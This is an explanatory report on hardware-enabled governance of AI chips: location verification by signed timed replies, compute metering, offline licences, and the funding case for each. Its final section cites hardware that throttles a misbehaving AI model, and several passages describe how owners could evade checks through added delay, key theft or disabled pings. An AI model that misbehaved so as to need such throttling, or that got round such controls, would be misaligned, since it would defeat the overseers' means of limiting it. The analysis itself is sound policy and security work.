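# Funding the engineering of hardware-enabled governance for AI chips

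## AI chips, hardware-enabled mechanisms and the funding question

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of AI chips, or of the firmware and equipment attached to them, that verify or limit how people use the chips. One kind would show which country a chip is in. Others would count how much computation it has done, or limit its speed until its owner obtains a licence. Philanthropists have so far put a few million dollars into designs and prototypes. Whether much more money would be useful depends partly on the engineering and partly on who else would pay for the work.

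### AI chips as a point of control

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are the best known; Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project (an attempt to build one of the most capable models of its day) needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

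*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through this hardware. Anyone who has the files can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an official can count. A building with thousands of them also draws enough power for outsiders to notice. Their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

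*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of small known owners and unknown ones. Fewer chips can be traced to a specific building, as Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Huawei, which accounted for about 6% of units in 2025, has its own manufacturing chain.

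### What a hardware-enabled mechanism is

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines these mechanisms broadly. The hardware may be a network card or a switch as well as the AI chip, and the mechanism may require only new software that uses the chip's existing security features, with no new silicon. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a design of this kind, which would disable chips that lack an up-to-date licence. Existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they have a few fairly common security features.

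The iPhone is an everyday precedent, since its hardware is designed partly to stop owners from running apps that Apple has not approved. Owners cannot easily get around this restriction, even though they have the device and can open it up. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recalls a bad precedent, the Clipper chip. This US National Security Agency device had a built-in back door through which officials could read private data. Chipmakers and their customers have reason to ask whether a proposed mechanism is more like the iPhone or the Clipper chip.

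Most HEM designs depend on the same few pieces of security engineering. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls the device's hardware, and makers can often update it after sale. A secret key is a long number that the chip holds and never reveals. It has a matching public key, which anyone may know. The chip signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot, in practice, forge one.

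Secure boot uses signatures to control what firmware runs. When the chip powers on, a small program fixed in it at the factory checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware and starts that piece only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next, and so on. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, calls this a chain of trust and notes that a model's weights need a separate check because they usually load after the boot has finished. If a commercial chip accepts only firmware signed by its maker, an outside team with a grant cannot install its own version without the maker's help.

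Attestation is a device's signed statement about itself, which others can check came from that device. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the statement may cover the hardware's identity, configuration and operating state. In a typical exchange, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of its firmware, combines it with the random number and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Google already checks the chips in its own data centres remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald on modern GPUs' ability to attest to their identity.

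Attestation proves only that whoever responded has the chip's secret key. An attacker who extracts the key can make any computer, anywhere, pose as the chip. Commercial security features usually don't have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, which is why CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) says they need hardening before anyone relies on them when an adversary holds the chip.

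### Three purposes

The case for HEMs rests on three uses: enforcing export controls, securing model weights and verifying international agreements on AI development. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* lists all three.

Export control enforcement is the most immediate use for hardware-enabled mechanisms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but neither the seller nor the Commerce Department can reliably learn who holds a chip after it is exported. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. The shipment would have been harder to hide if the chips could prove roughly where they were. O'Gara and colleagues add that such proof might spare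 third countries from new restrictions, though they expect governments to demand extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a file that a thief can copy. To make theft harder, chips could encrypt the data they send one another, or a device could limit the traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 500-gigabyte file would take 58 days to copy out. Unlike the other two purposes, protecting weights is something the chip's owner wants. AI developers already hire people for hardware security, so some of the work would go ahead without donors.

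Verifying agreements between governments is the most ambitious use of HEMs and has the weakest commercial demand. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI governance institute, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years with serious effort. One scheme in the paper calls for narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a jointly checked data centre for computations that neither side may see in full. Even a perfect HEM would cover only the chips that carry it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that enforcement would fail first with hidden stocks of existing chips, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings and a HEM does nothing about undeclared chips.

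### Minimal, covert and overt adversaries

In security work, an adversary is anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, hostile or not. CNAS distinguishes three adversarial settings, which have become the field's standard classes. A minimal adversary, such as an ordinary company, is not looking for ways to break the rules. A covert adversary will break them if it expects to get away with it. An overt adversary, such as a rival state, cares little about being caught and may break them openly.

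Longview Philanthropy aims its money at the covert class. It believes that outsiders can verify what minimal adversaries do without any HEM, and that overt ones would probably succeed in tampering whatever the engineers did. A rough inequality shows why the middle is attractive. Someone gains by cheating when

*G − C > p × L*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *C* the cost of defeating the mechanism, *p* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss that follows discovery. A HEM can raise both *C* and *p*. For an overt adversary *L* is close to zero, so *p* hardly matters and the engineers must make *C* enormous. For a covert one, a moderate *C* and a decent *p* may be enough.

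The loss *L*, however, has to come from outside the chip, from courts, inspectors or diplomats. This makes smugglers hard to deter, because a shell company that dissolves once the chips have gone loses little if a server later detects that they are missing. Against such a company, detection helps mainly by exposing the resellers and routes behind it, or by triggering something that makes the chips less useful on arrival.

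Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, instead classifies adversaries by type, as commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups or nation states. An adversary can be classified under both schemes. A government that has signed a treaty and wants to stay in it is covert by motive, but it also has a nation state's resources, such as a national laboratory. It is probably the hardest opponent against which a HEM could still be useful. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be judged by whether it reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than by whether it can resist all tampering. CNAS likewise thinks visible traces of tampering could suffice where inspectors can occasionally look at the chips.

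### From a prototype to a mass-produced feature

A prototype shows that a mechanism works on a few chips, usually run by people who want it to work, whereas a mass-produced feature has to work on hundreds of thousands of chips without slowing them noticeably, and some of their owners will try to defeat it. Engineers describe this gap with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Levels 5 and 6 mean that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. Ansari groups the levels into four bands and applies them to 20 proposed mechanisms.

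| TRL | Ansari's rating | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | A concept with no clear route to building it |
| 2–3 | Requires R&D | Technically plausible, no working prototype |
| 4–6 | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| 7–9 | Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist |

A rating means little without a specified adversary. Software that recognises AI training from power and network data is deployable on Ansari's scale if the customer cooperates, but only near-term if the customer disguises the work.

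CNAS estimated that a full set of on-chip mechanisms would take leading firms 18 months to four years of technical effort. Ansari allows another four years for enough of the new chips to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Longview therefore preferred firmware updates and retrofits (additions to existing chips or data centres). It wanted mechanisms that could be implemented within one to five years.

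Research and production have different natural funders. CNAS expects the large majority of the research to happen inside the firms that design and sell the chips, since only those firms can change the chips. It says academic and commercial security laboratories could develop such things as tamper-resistant enclosures. Philanthropists can fund that outside work, as can public bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or NIST, the US standards institute. Chipmakers pay for production, as do their customers through chip prices. Governments can require chipmakers to include the mechanisms or reward them for doing so. CNAS suggested promising easier access to export markets to firms that build in specified security features, a reward that would cost no public money.

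Chipmakers sometimes pay to develop verification tools without a grant. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those GPUs are about 1% of the Nvidia AI chips shipped by late 2025. The Chip Security Act would put more pressure on chipmakers; congressional leaders have cleared it for the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

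### The funding question

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can spend in a given period before extra money buys little. In HEM research, the limit may well be the number of qualified people, since the work combines hardware security, cryptography and machine learning, and specialists in those fields rarely meet.

Marginal return is what the next dollar buys, which can differ from what the average dollar has bought so far. The first team to build a working location check may establish whether the idea is sound, but a fifth team building one would add much less, even if the five projects together look like good value.

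A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If a grant leads Nvidia to ship a feature a year earlier, its effect is one extra year of that feature. If another donor would have paid for the same project, the grant's effect is whatever that donor funds instead.

The question for a donor is then how much HEM research could spend over the next few years before the marginal return falls below that of the donor's best alternative, counting only results that would not have happened without the donor's money. Nobody can calculate this precisely, but need alone does not justify a grant, since the chipmaker may be about to build a badly needed mechanism anyway.

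Donors expect so much money that they have begun to ask which projects can absorb large sums. The 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion for the year, growing about 1.6-fold annually. It guesses that more than $100 billion in present value will eventually be available, while funding such nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would take only about $7 billion. The post presents these figures as rough. Much of the expected money is Anthropic stock. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

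Sums this large are hard to give away through ordinary grants. To give away $1 billion a year in grants of $500,000, funders would have to find and assess 2,000 projects a year. A programme that could use $50 million well would save much of that work, and engineering seems a likely place to find one because laboratories, equipment and test chips are expensive. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total through its call, at most about 0.6% of the post's figure for 2026. To interest donors giving at the new scale, HEM research would have to absorb several times that amount without the extra money going to weaker teams or to work that chipmakers already plan to do.

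## Location verification

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is after its sale. It is the hardware-enabled mechanism closest to wide use, since Nvidia already offers software for it. Export officials need such a check because Nvidia usually doesn't build the servers that contain its chips or sell them to the final customer. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described how a server company sells to a buyer that looks legitimate and the server ends up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

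GPS is poorly suited to verifying the location of AI chips. A GPS receiver only receives signals, so whoever controls the building can broadcast a stronger false one nearby. Satellite signals also often fail to get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared the options and favoured measuring signal delay instead.

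### How a timed reply limits distance

The delay-based method, usually called ping-based verification, has four steps.

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
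4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is

*d ≤ v × t / 2*

where *d* is the distance between server and chip, *t* the round-trip time and *v* the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The division by two is there because the signal goes out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, cannot answer a Singapore server over fibre in less than 2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 ms. If a genuine reply reaches Singapore in 5 ms, the chip isn't in Shenzhen.

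Signals travel faster by radio than through fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. *AI Compute Governance*, a LessWrong post, describes a version of the method that uses this speed as the limit, since no signal can exceed it. A 5 ms reply then proves only that the chip is within 750 km. A cautious verifier would accept the wider circle, because a well-funded cheat could build a microwave link.

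This matters more for some borders than for others. The table gives the shortest possible reply times between a few pairs of places, based on approximate straight-line distances.

| Landmark server | Place to rule out | Distance | Minimum over fibre | Minimum at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Singapore | Southern Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
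| Fukuoka | Shanghai | 880 km | 8.8 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms |

Location is easy to verify in Singapore and Malaysia, where much of the concern about smuggling lies. It is hard to verify in Taiwan, because a chip that is really there must complete the whole exchange with the server, including signing, in under 2.5 ms. Each millisecond spent on signing adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. The server could subtract a standard allowance for signing, but an owner who made the chip sign faster could use the time saved to move it farther away.

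Internet traffic also takes detours and waits in queues. These delays can only lengthen the reply time, so geolocation software typically takes 10 to 20 readings from each landmark and keeps the shortest. That reading sets the chip's maximum distance from the landmark, which forms a circle on the map. The chip must be where the circles from all the landmarks overlap, so any claimed location outside that area is false. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented GPUs, because a cloud company's own region label doesn't prove where a GPU is. Of the 169 measurement points that responded in its test, one reported a reply in under a millisecond even though its registered location was much too far away for that, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong location. Software can discard a single outlier, but a network that supports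 export enforcement would need landmarks whose positions someone has checked.

### Delay, stolen keys and missing replies

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. The owner can't make it look nearer, because the chip would have to sign a random number before receiving it, and the number can't be predicted. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen therefore gains nothing by changing the delay. Added delay can at most leave an honest chip's location unproven, which an honest owner has no reason to want.

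Ordinary internet geolocation can be fooled because its pings are unsigned and its software uses delays to estimate a position instead of a maximum distance. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes how attackers can lengthen some delays and fake shorter ones for others, making a computer appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of any location they choose.

Press accounts differ on the best accuracy that a 2026 CSET analysis by Kyle Miller and Feldgoise found achievable. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) puts it at about 20 km, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts it at about 20 miles. Either is much finer than the 100 to 500 km that Longview Philanthropy considered good enough for policy. This accuracy would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not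 which of two data centres in the same city, and an owner can make it worse by adding delay.

Key theft is more serious because a cheap computer in Singapore could use the stolen key to respond to location checks as if it were a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls key theft the main security issue for remote location checks.

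The server around the chip is another weak point. A GPU normally reaches the internet through a host processor, the general-purpose CPU in the same machine. If the CPU does the signing, the verifier has to trust the CPU, and an owner might leave the CPU in place and move the GPU.

Chips that are switched off, disconnected or in a warehouse don't reply to pings. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little during shipping and storage, which is when a smuggler would divert chips. A missing reply is informative only if someone keeps a register of chips and their expected locations, and if owners must connect them. Even then, many missing replies will have innocent causes. If 1% of the roughly 100,000 GPUs covered by Nvidia's tool were offline for repairs on a given day, an investigator would have about 1,000 missing replies to explain.

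A location check also does not identify the person using the chip. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reported that UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, had examined the published weights of several Chinese models and found statistical patterns that matched the number of processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The group's method can identify the type of chip but not where the chips were. If the developers rented them in a permitted country, they would all have passed a location check.

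### From the first prototype to Nvidia's software

Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer. Longview's 2025 call for proposals mentions an initial prototype and lists its shortcomings. The prototype's location estimates needed to be more accurate, perhaps with the help of satellite links or better network maps, and its replies needed to be faster (under 5 ms, for example). It also relied on the CPU being trustworthy, which Longview suggested fixing either by signing inside Nvidia's hardware or by encrypting the path from the GPU through the host to the landmark server. Nobody had yet assessed how well the system would resist key extraction, or how accurate its estimates would be if an owner deliberately added delay.

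Nvidia then built its own version, an optional monitoring service it announced in December 2025. It said that customers install the software themselves and that the software can read data from a GPU but not change its settings. It also said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The announcement was mostly about power use, overheating and faulty parts. The location feature came out through the press, when an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

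The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. According to Nvidia's technical description, a small open-source program on each server collects a signed attestation of the GPU's identity, and an Nvidia service checks it daily or on demand.

The same description doesn't explain how the software times replies or calculates a location. It says customers can view their GPUs by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same site, but a customer's own grouping is not evidence of where the machines are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia also hasn't explained how it will verify location during official audits. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the software would resist an owner who wanted to falsify a GPU's location.

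Signed identity checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets the health monitoring without attestation. This gap is important because a location reading without proof of identity shows where a computer is but not which chip is in it. TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring support for Hopper and the still older Ampere chips in late 2025.

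Nvidia's requirement, announced on 30 November 2026, applies to neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the new measures to matter most for Nvidia's partners in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. The announcement gave no start date or list of covered chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has also disclosed no penalties for operators who don't comply. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites.

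### Fingerprints in place of keys

One way to guard against key theft is to identify the chip without a key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) uses the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Its program makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they do so, which varies from chip to chip.

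The program takes a seed, a random number that determines which parts of each processing unit race and how long they pause first. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprint were always the same, an owner could record it and replay it from anywhere. Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later, a landmark server would send one unused seed, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the one stored for that seed.

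Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the maker's records and the other two as later checks. One run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The result is encouraging for identification but much less so for location, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. A millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 km, so an owner who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program or overclock the chip (run it above its rated speed). The program would be useful for timing only if it took far less time to run, or if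 its fastest possible running time were known to within a few milliseconds.

Registering enough seeds for one check a week over five years would also occupy each chip for about 1.7 hours before sale, assuming eight runs per seed, as in the test. Chips already in use would need to be registered at a site where someone could confirm which chip was which.

Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay stable after a chip has been shipped, restarted or run at a different temperature, or whether they remain distinct among hundreds of thousands of chips. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to reproduce its fingerprint without having the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had broken the known ones would still risk being caught by an unfamiliar one. They also say that inside knowledge of how the GPU works,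 which Nvidia has, would help greatly.

### Hoefer's objections and the replies

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) opposed an early version of the Chip Security Act, the US bill that would require location verification. He argued that tracking is not feasible at scale, would create new security holes, and would impose costs on honest companies while smuggling continued.

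Hoefer expected tracking to need vast infrastructure and international cooperation, but a year and a half later one company's software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This weakens the argument about scale by showing that installation is practical. It provides little evidence of whether the software can resist cheating, because customers have so far installed it voluntarily.

His point about context is stronger. Location verification can help with smuggled chips but not with rented ones, because a GPU in a Singapore server has the same coordinates whether an American company or an intermediary with ties to China is using it. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access to address this problem, in force since 19 November 2026.

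Hoefer also claimed that someone could easily disable pings or route them through proxy networks, in which another computer passes the messages along. He is right about unsigned pings. A proxy doesn't help with signed pings, because only the chip has the key and the detour slows the reply. Disabling signed pings is still easy, and it leaves the verifier with a missing reply to investigate but no location.

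Hoefer feared that beacons or "call home" features would attract hackers and reveal the location of sensitive sites. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). A ping system can also report only whether a chip is in a permitted region, without revealing its exact location, if the operator designs it that way. But monitoring software connected to thousands of valuable servers is an attractive target whatever it reports. Nvidia's decision to publish its program's source code lets customers check what the program collects, but they can't inspect the Nvidia service that receives the data.

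The cost to honest firms looks small for AI chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon, who studied in 2020 what it would take to embed location tracking in a microcontroller, a simple chip for everyday devices. Secure programming and testing would have raised its price from $2 to $5, so Infineon settled for cryptographic proof of origin. An extra $3 would be only about 0.01% of the launch price of an H100. Staff time for investigating false alarms is probably the larger expense.

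The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the method, concedes that software or firmware is easier to deceive than a tamper-proof mechanism built into the chip, but argues that a big smuggling operation would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. The smuggler in CNAS's example would have needed 2,400 stolen keys, one for each chip. This protection disappears if somebody finds a flaw that lets software extract the key from every chip of a given model, so it depends on thorough security testing.

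Hoefer would prefer better vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud services and diplomacy. These measures can work alongside location checks, and IAPS expects regulators to use location data mainly to decide which cases to investigate. CSET similarly recommended a ping system backed by a small number of physical inspections, after comparing methods and judging these the two best ways to verify location, with pings the more cost-effective. Remote video tours are cheaper than visits, but an owner can stage them or now generate them with AI.

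The ping method can show that a connected chip with an intact key is not in China, so "mirage" doesn't describe it, though the word is fair for real-time tracking of every chip and its user.

### Engineering that outside money could still buy

Donors can add little to the basic software for Nvidia's newest chips, because Nvidia's product already provides most of it. Their money would be more useful for older chips such as Hopper, which already exist in large numbers and which Fleet Intelligence cannot yet attest. A working, openly published scheme would cover them. Other designers' chips need something similar. These projects may be limited more by chipmakers' cooperation than by money, because moving the signing step from the CPU into the GPU probably requires firmware that only the chip's maker can approve.

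An independent landmark network is easier for outsiders to build. Nvidia sells the chips, writes the software and, by TRT World's account, runs the servers that time the replies. A regulator may accept readings produced this way, but a foreign government probably would not. Longview wanted either open-source code or an organisation that could offer verification as a service. It may not need to create such an organisation from scratch, since ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) promotes existing commercial technology for the purpose. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the bill passing. Because it is already in the market, a grant for another such service is also less certain to change anything.

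Outside funders have more reason to fund adversarial tests, because a chipmaker has little incentive to publish ways of fooling its own product. A team could add delays, relay messages between cities and try to separate the GPU from its host, then report how far the location reading moved.

Fingerprinting is at an earlier stage and cheap to pursue. Tee and Happel did their work on a research fellowship, and their 480 runs used about 23 minutes of GPU time. Repeating the test on 10,000 chips, with ten seeds and ten runs per seed, would take roughly 800 GPU-hours. It would be harder to get access to 10,000 different chips, which would require a large cloud company's agreement, and to find people skilled enough to attack the method.

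IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a basic, software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is at most half of the smallest total Longview expected to award in its 2025 call. Independent testing and work on fingerprints would raise the cost, but probably not to tens of millions of dollars. A mechanism built into the chip could cost far more to develop, and a donor who funded the research would still need a chipmaker to manufacture it.

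## Usage metering, licences and flexible guarantees

A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing. A GPU in a permitted Singapore data centre might be answering customers' questions or training a model larger than a law or treaty allows. A usage meter would record how much computation the chip has done. Offline licensing would stop or slow the chip once it had done an approved amount. The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), adds a second processor that checks compliance with more complicated rules, which the people in charge of it can change after the chip is sold.

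### Metering

Regulators usually measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations or FLOP. A common approximation is

*C = 6 × N × D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it.

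Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens requires 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days, and each chip does 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall below the threshold. A meter could overcount by half and still place it there. So the meter doesn't have to be very precise, but its readings have to be hard to falsify. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that none of them has set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

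AI chips already count most of what a meter would need. The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink (the fast connection between GPUs) and PCIe (the slower connection to the host processor). But engineers built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter, but also the least secure against an owner who wants to cheat.

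To make the readings trustworthy, O'Gara and colleagues would ideally collect them in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip would use its secret key to sign a statement that it did, say, 6 × 10²⁰ operations between two dates, and outsiders would check the signature as they do in attestation. The running total would also have to survive a loss of power, or an owner could erase the record of a week's work by switching the chip off.

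Engineers still have to choose what to count. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, partly because every AI chip can track them. A chip with several clocks can also compare their counts to detect tampering. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, the example run would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ cycles per chip. A chip left on but idle for the same 17 days could record the same number, so cycles measure time more than work. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, including memory traffic, energy and uses of the arithmetic units. Floating-point and integer arithmetic need separate counters, since a developer could otherwise move work to whichever kind was not counted. Several counters are harder to falsify than one because the false readings have to be consistent.

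Even an accurate meter records only how much work a chip does, not what the work is for. If meters on 10,000 chips record a total of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, an auditor knows that no model trained only on those chips in that period took more. The auditor can't tell from the total whether the developer trained one large model, trained six smaller ones, or spent most of the time on inference (running finished models for users). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for inference while the whole data centre works on one training run.

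A capable model can also stay below a compute threshold even when its computation is counted correctly. Ansari cites research on such loopholes. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer could also train a model above the threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below.

Signed counters would add little where a regulator trusts the cloud company, because the company's billing records already show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. They would be most useful where nobody trusts the operator, but today's counters are also easiest to falsify there. The counters themselves need little new research, so funding should go mainly to research on protecting them from tampering.

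### Offline licensing

A licence sets a limit on the usage that the meter measures. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a four-step process for doing this.

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator. The regulator returns a small signed file containing that number, a licence number and an allowance.
2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
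3. The chip stores the licence number in memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

The chip needs no internet connection because the owner can carry the file to it on a storage device. Petrie did not specify who the regulator would be, but he thought it should probably not be the chipmaker. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a national regulator or a treaty body, which could refuse renewals if the risks grew.

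The size of each licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. The example run needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations per chip. If the regulator issued that much in one licence, the run would finish even if the regulator changed its mind on the second day. If it issued 10²⁰ operations at a time, each licence would last about 70 hours, and a refusal would stop the run within three days. The regulator would have to issue 60,000 licences over the 17 days, but software could automate most of that work. Owners might also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

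Existing chips may run out of space to record used licences if each licence is small. The safest place to record the licence numbers is a set of one-time fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, three-day licences would use about 630 over five years. A chip could instead generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence that included it. That needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the regulator for every renewal and can't keep a spare licence ready.

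Designers also have to decide what a chip does when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a version by the research institute RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 17-day run would take almost five years. A milder slowdown leaves more room for cheating. At 20% of normal speed, the run would take 87 days, and an owner with five times as many chips could still finish in 17 days.

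Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested more selective ways to slow a chip. They designed these for a misbehaving AI model, but an expired licence could trigger the same circuits. Shrinking the L2 cache, a memory that all the chip's processing units share, to an eighth of its size slowed the stage in which a model reads its prompt by up to 80% and barely affected the stage in which it writes its answer. Making the cache respond more slowly instead slowed mainly the writing stage. The added circuits are tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements. The team tested only inference, in a simulator of Nvidia's A100, so it is not yet known how much the same changes would slow training.

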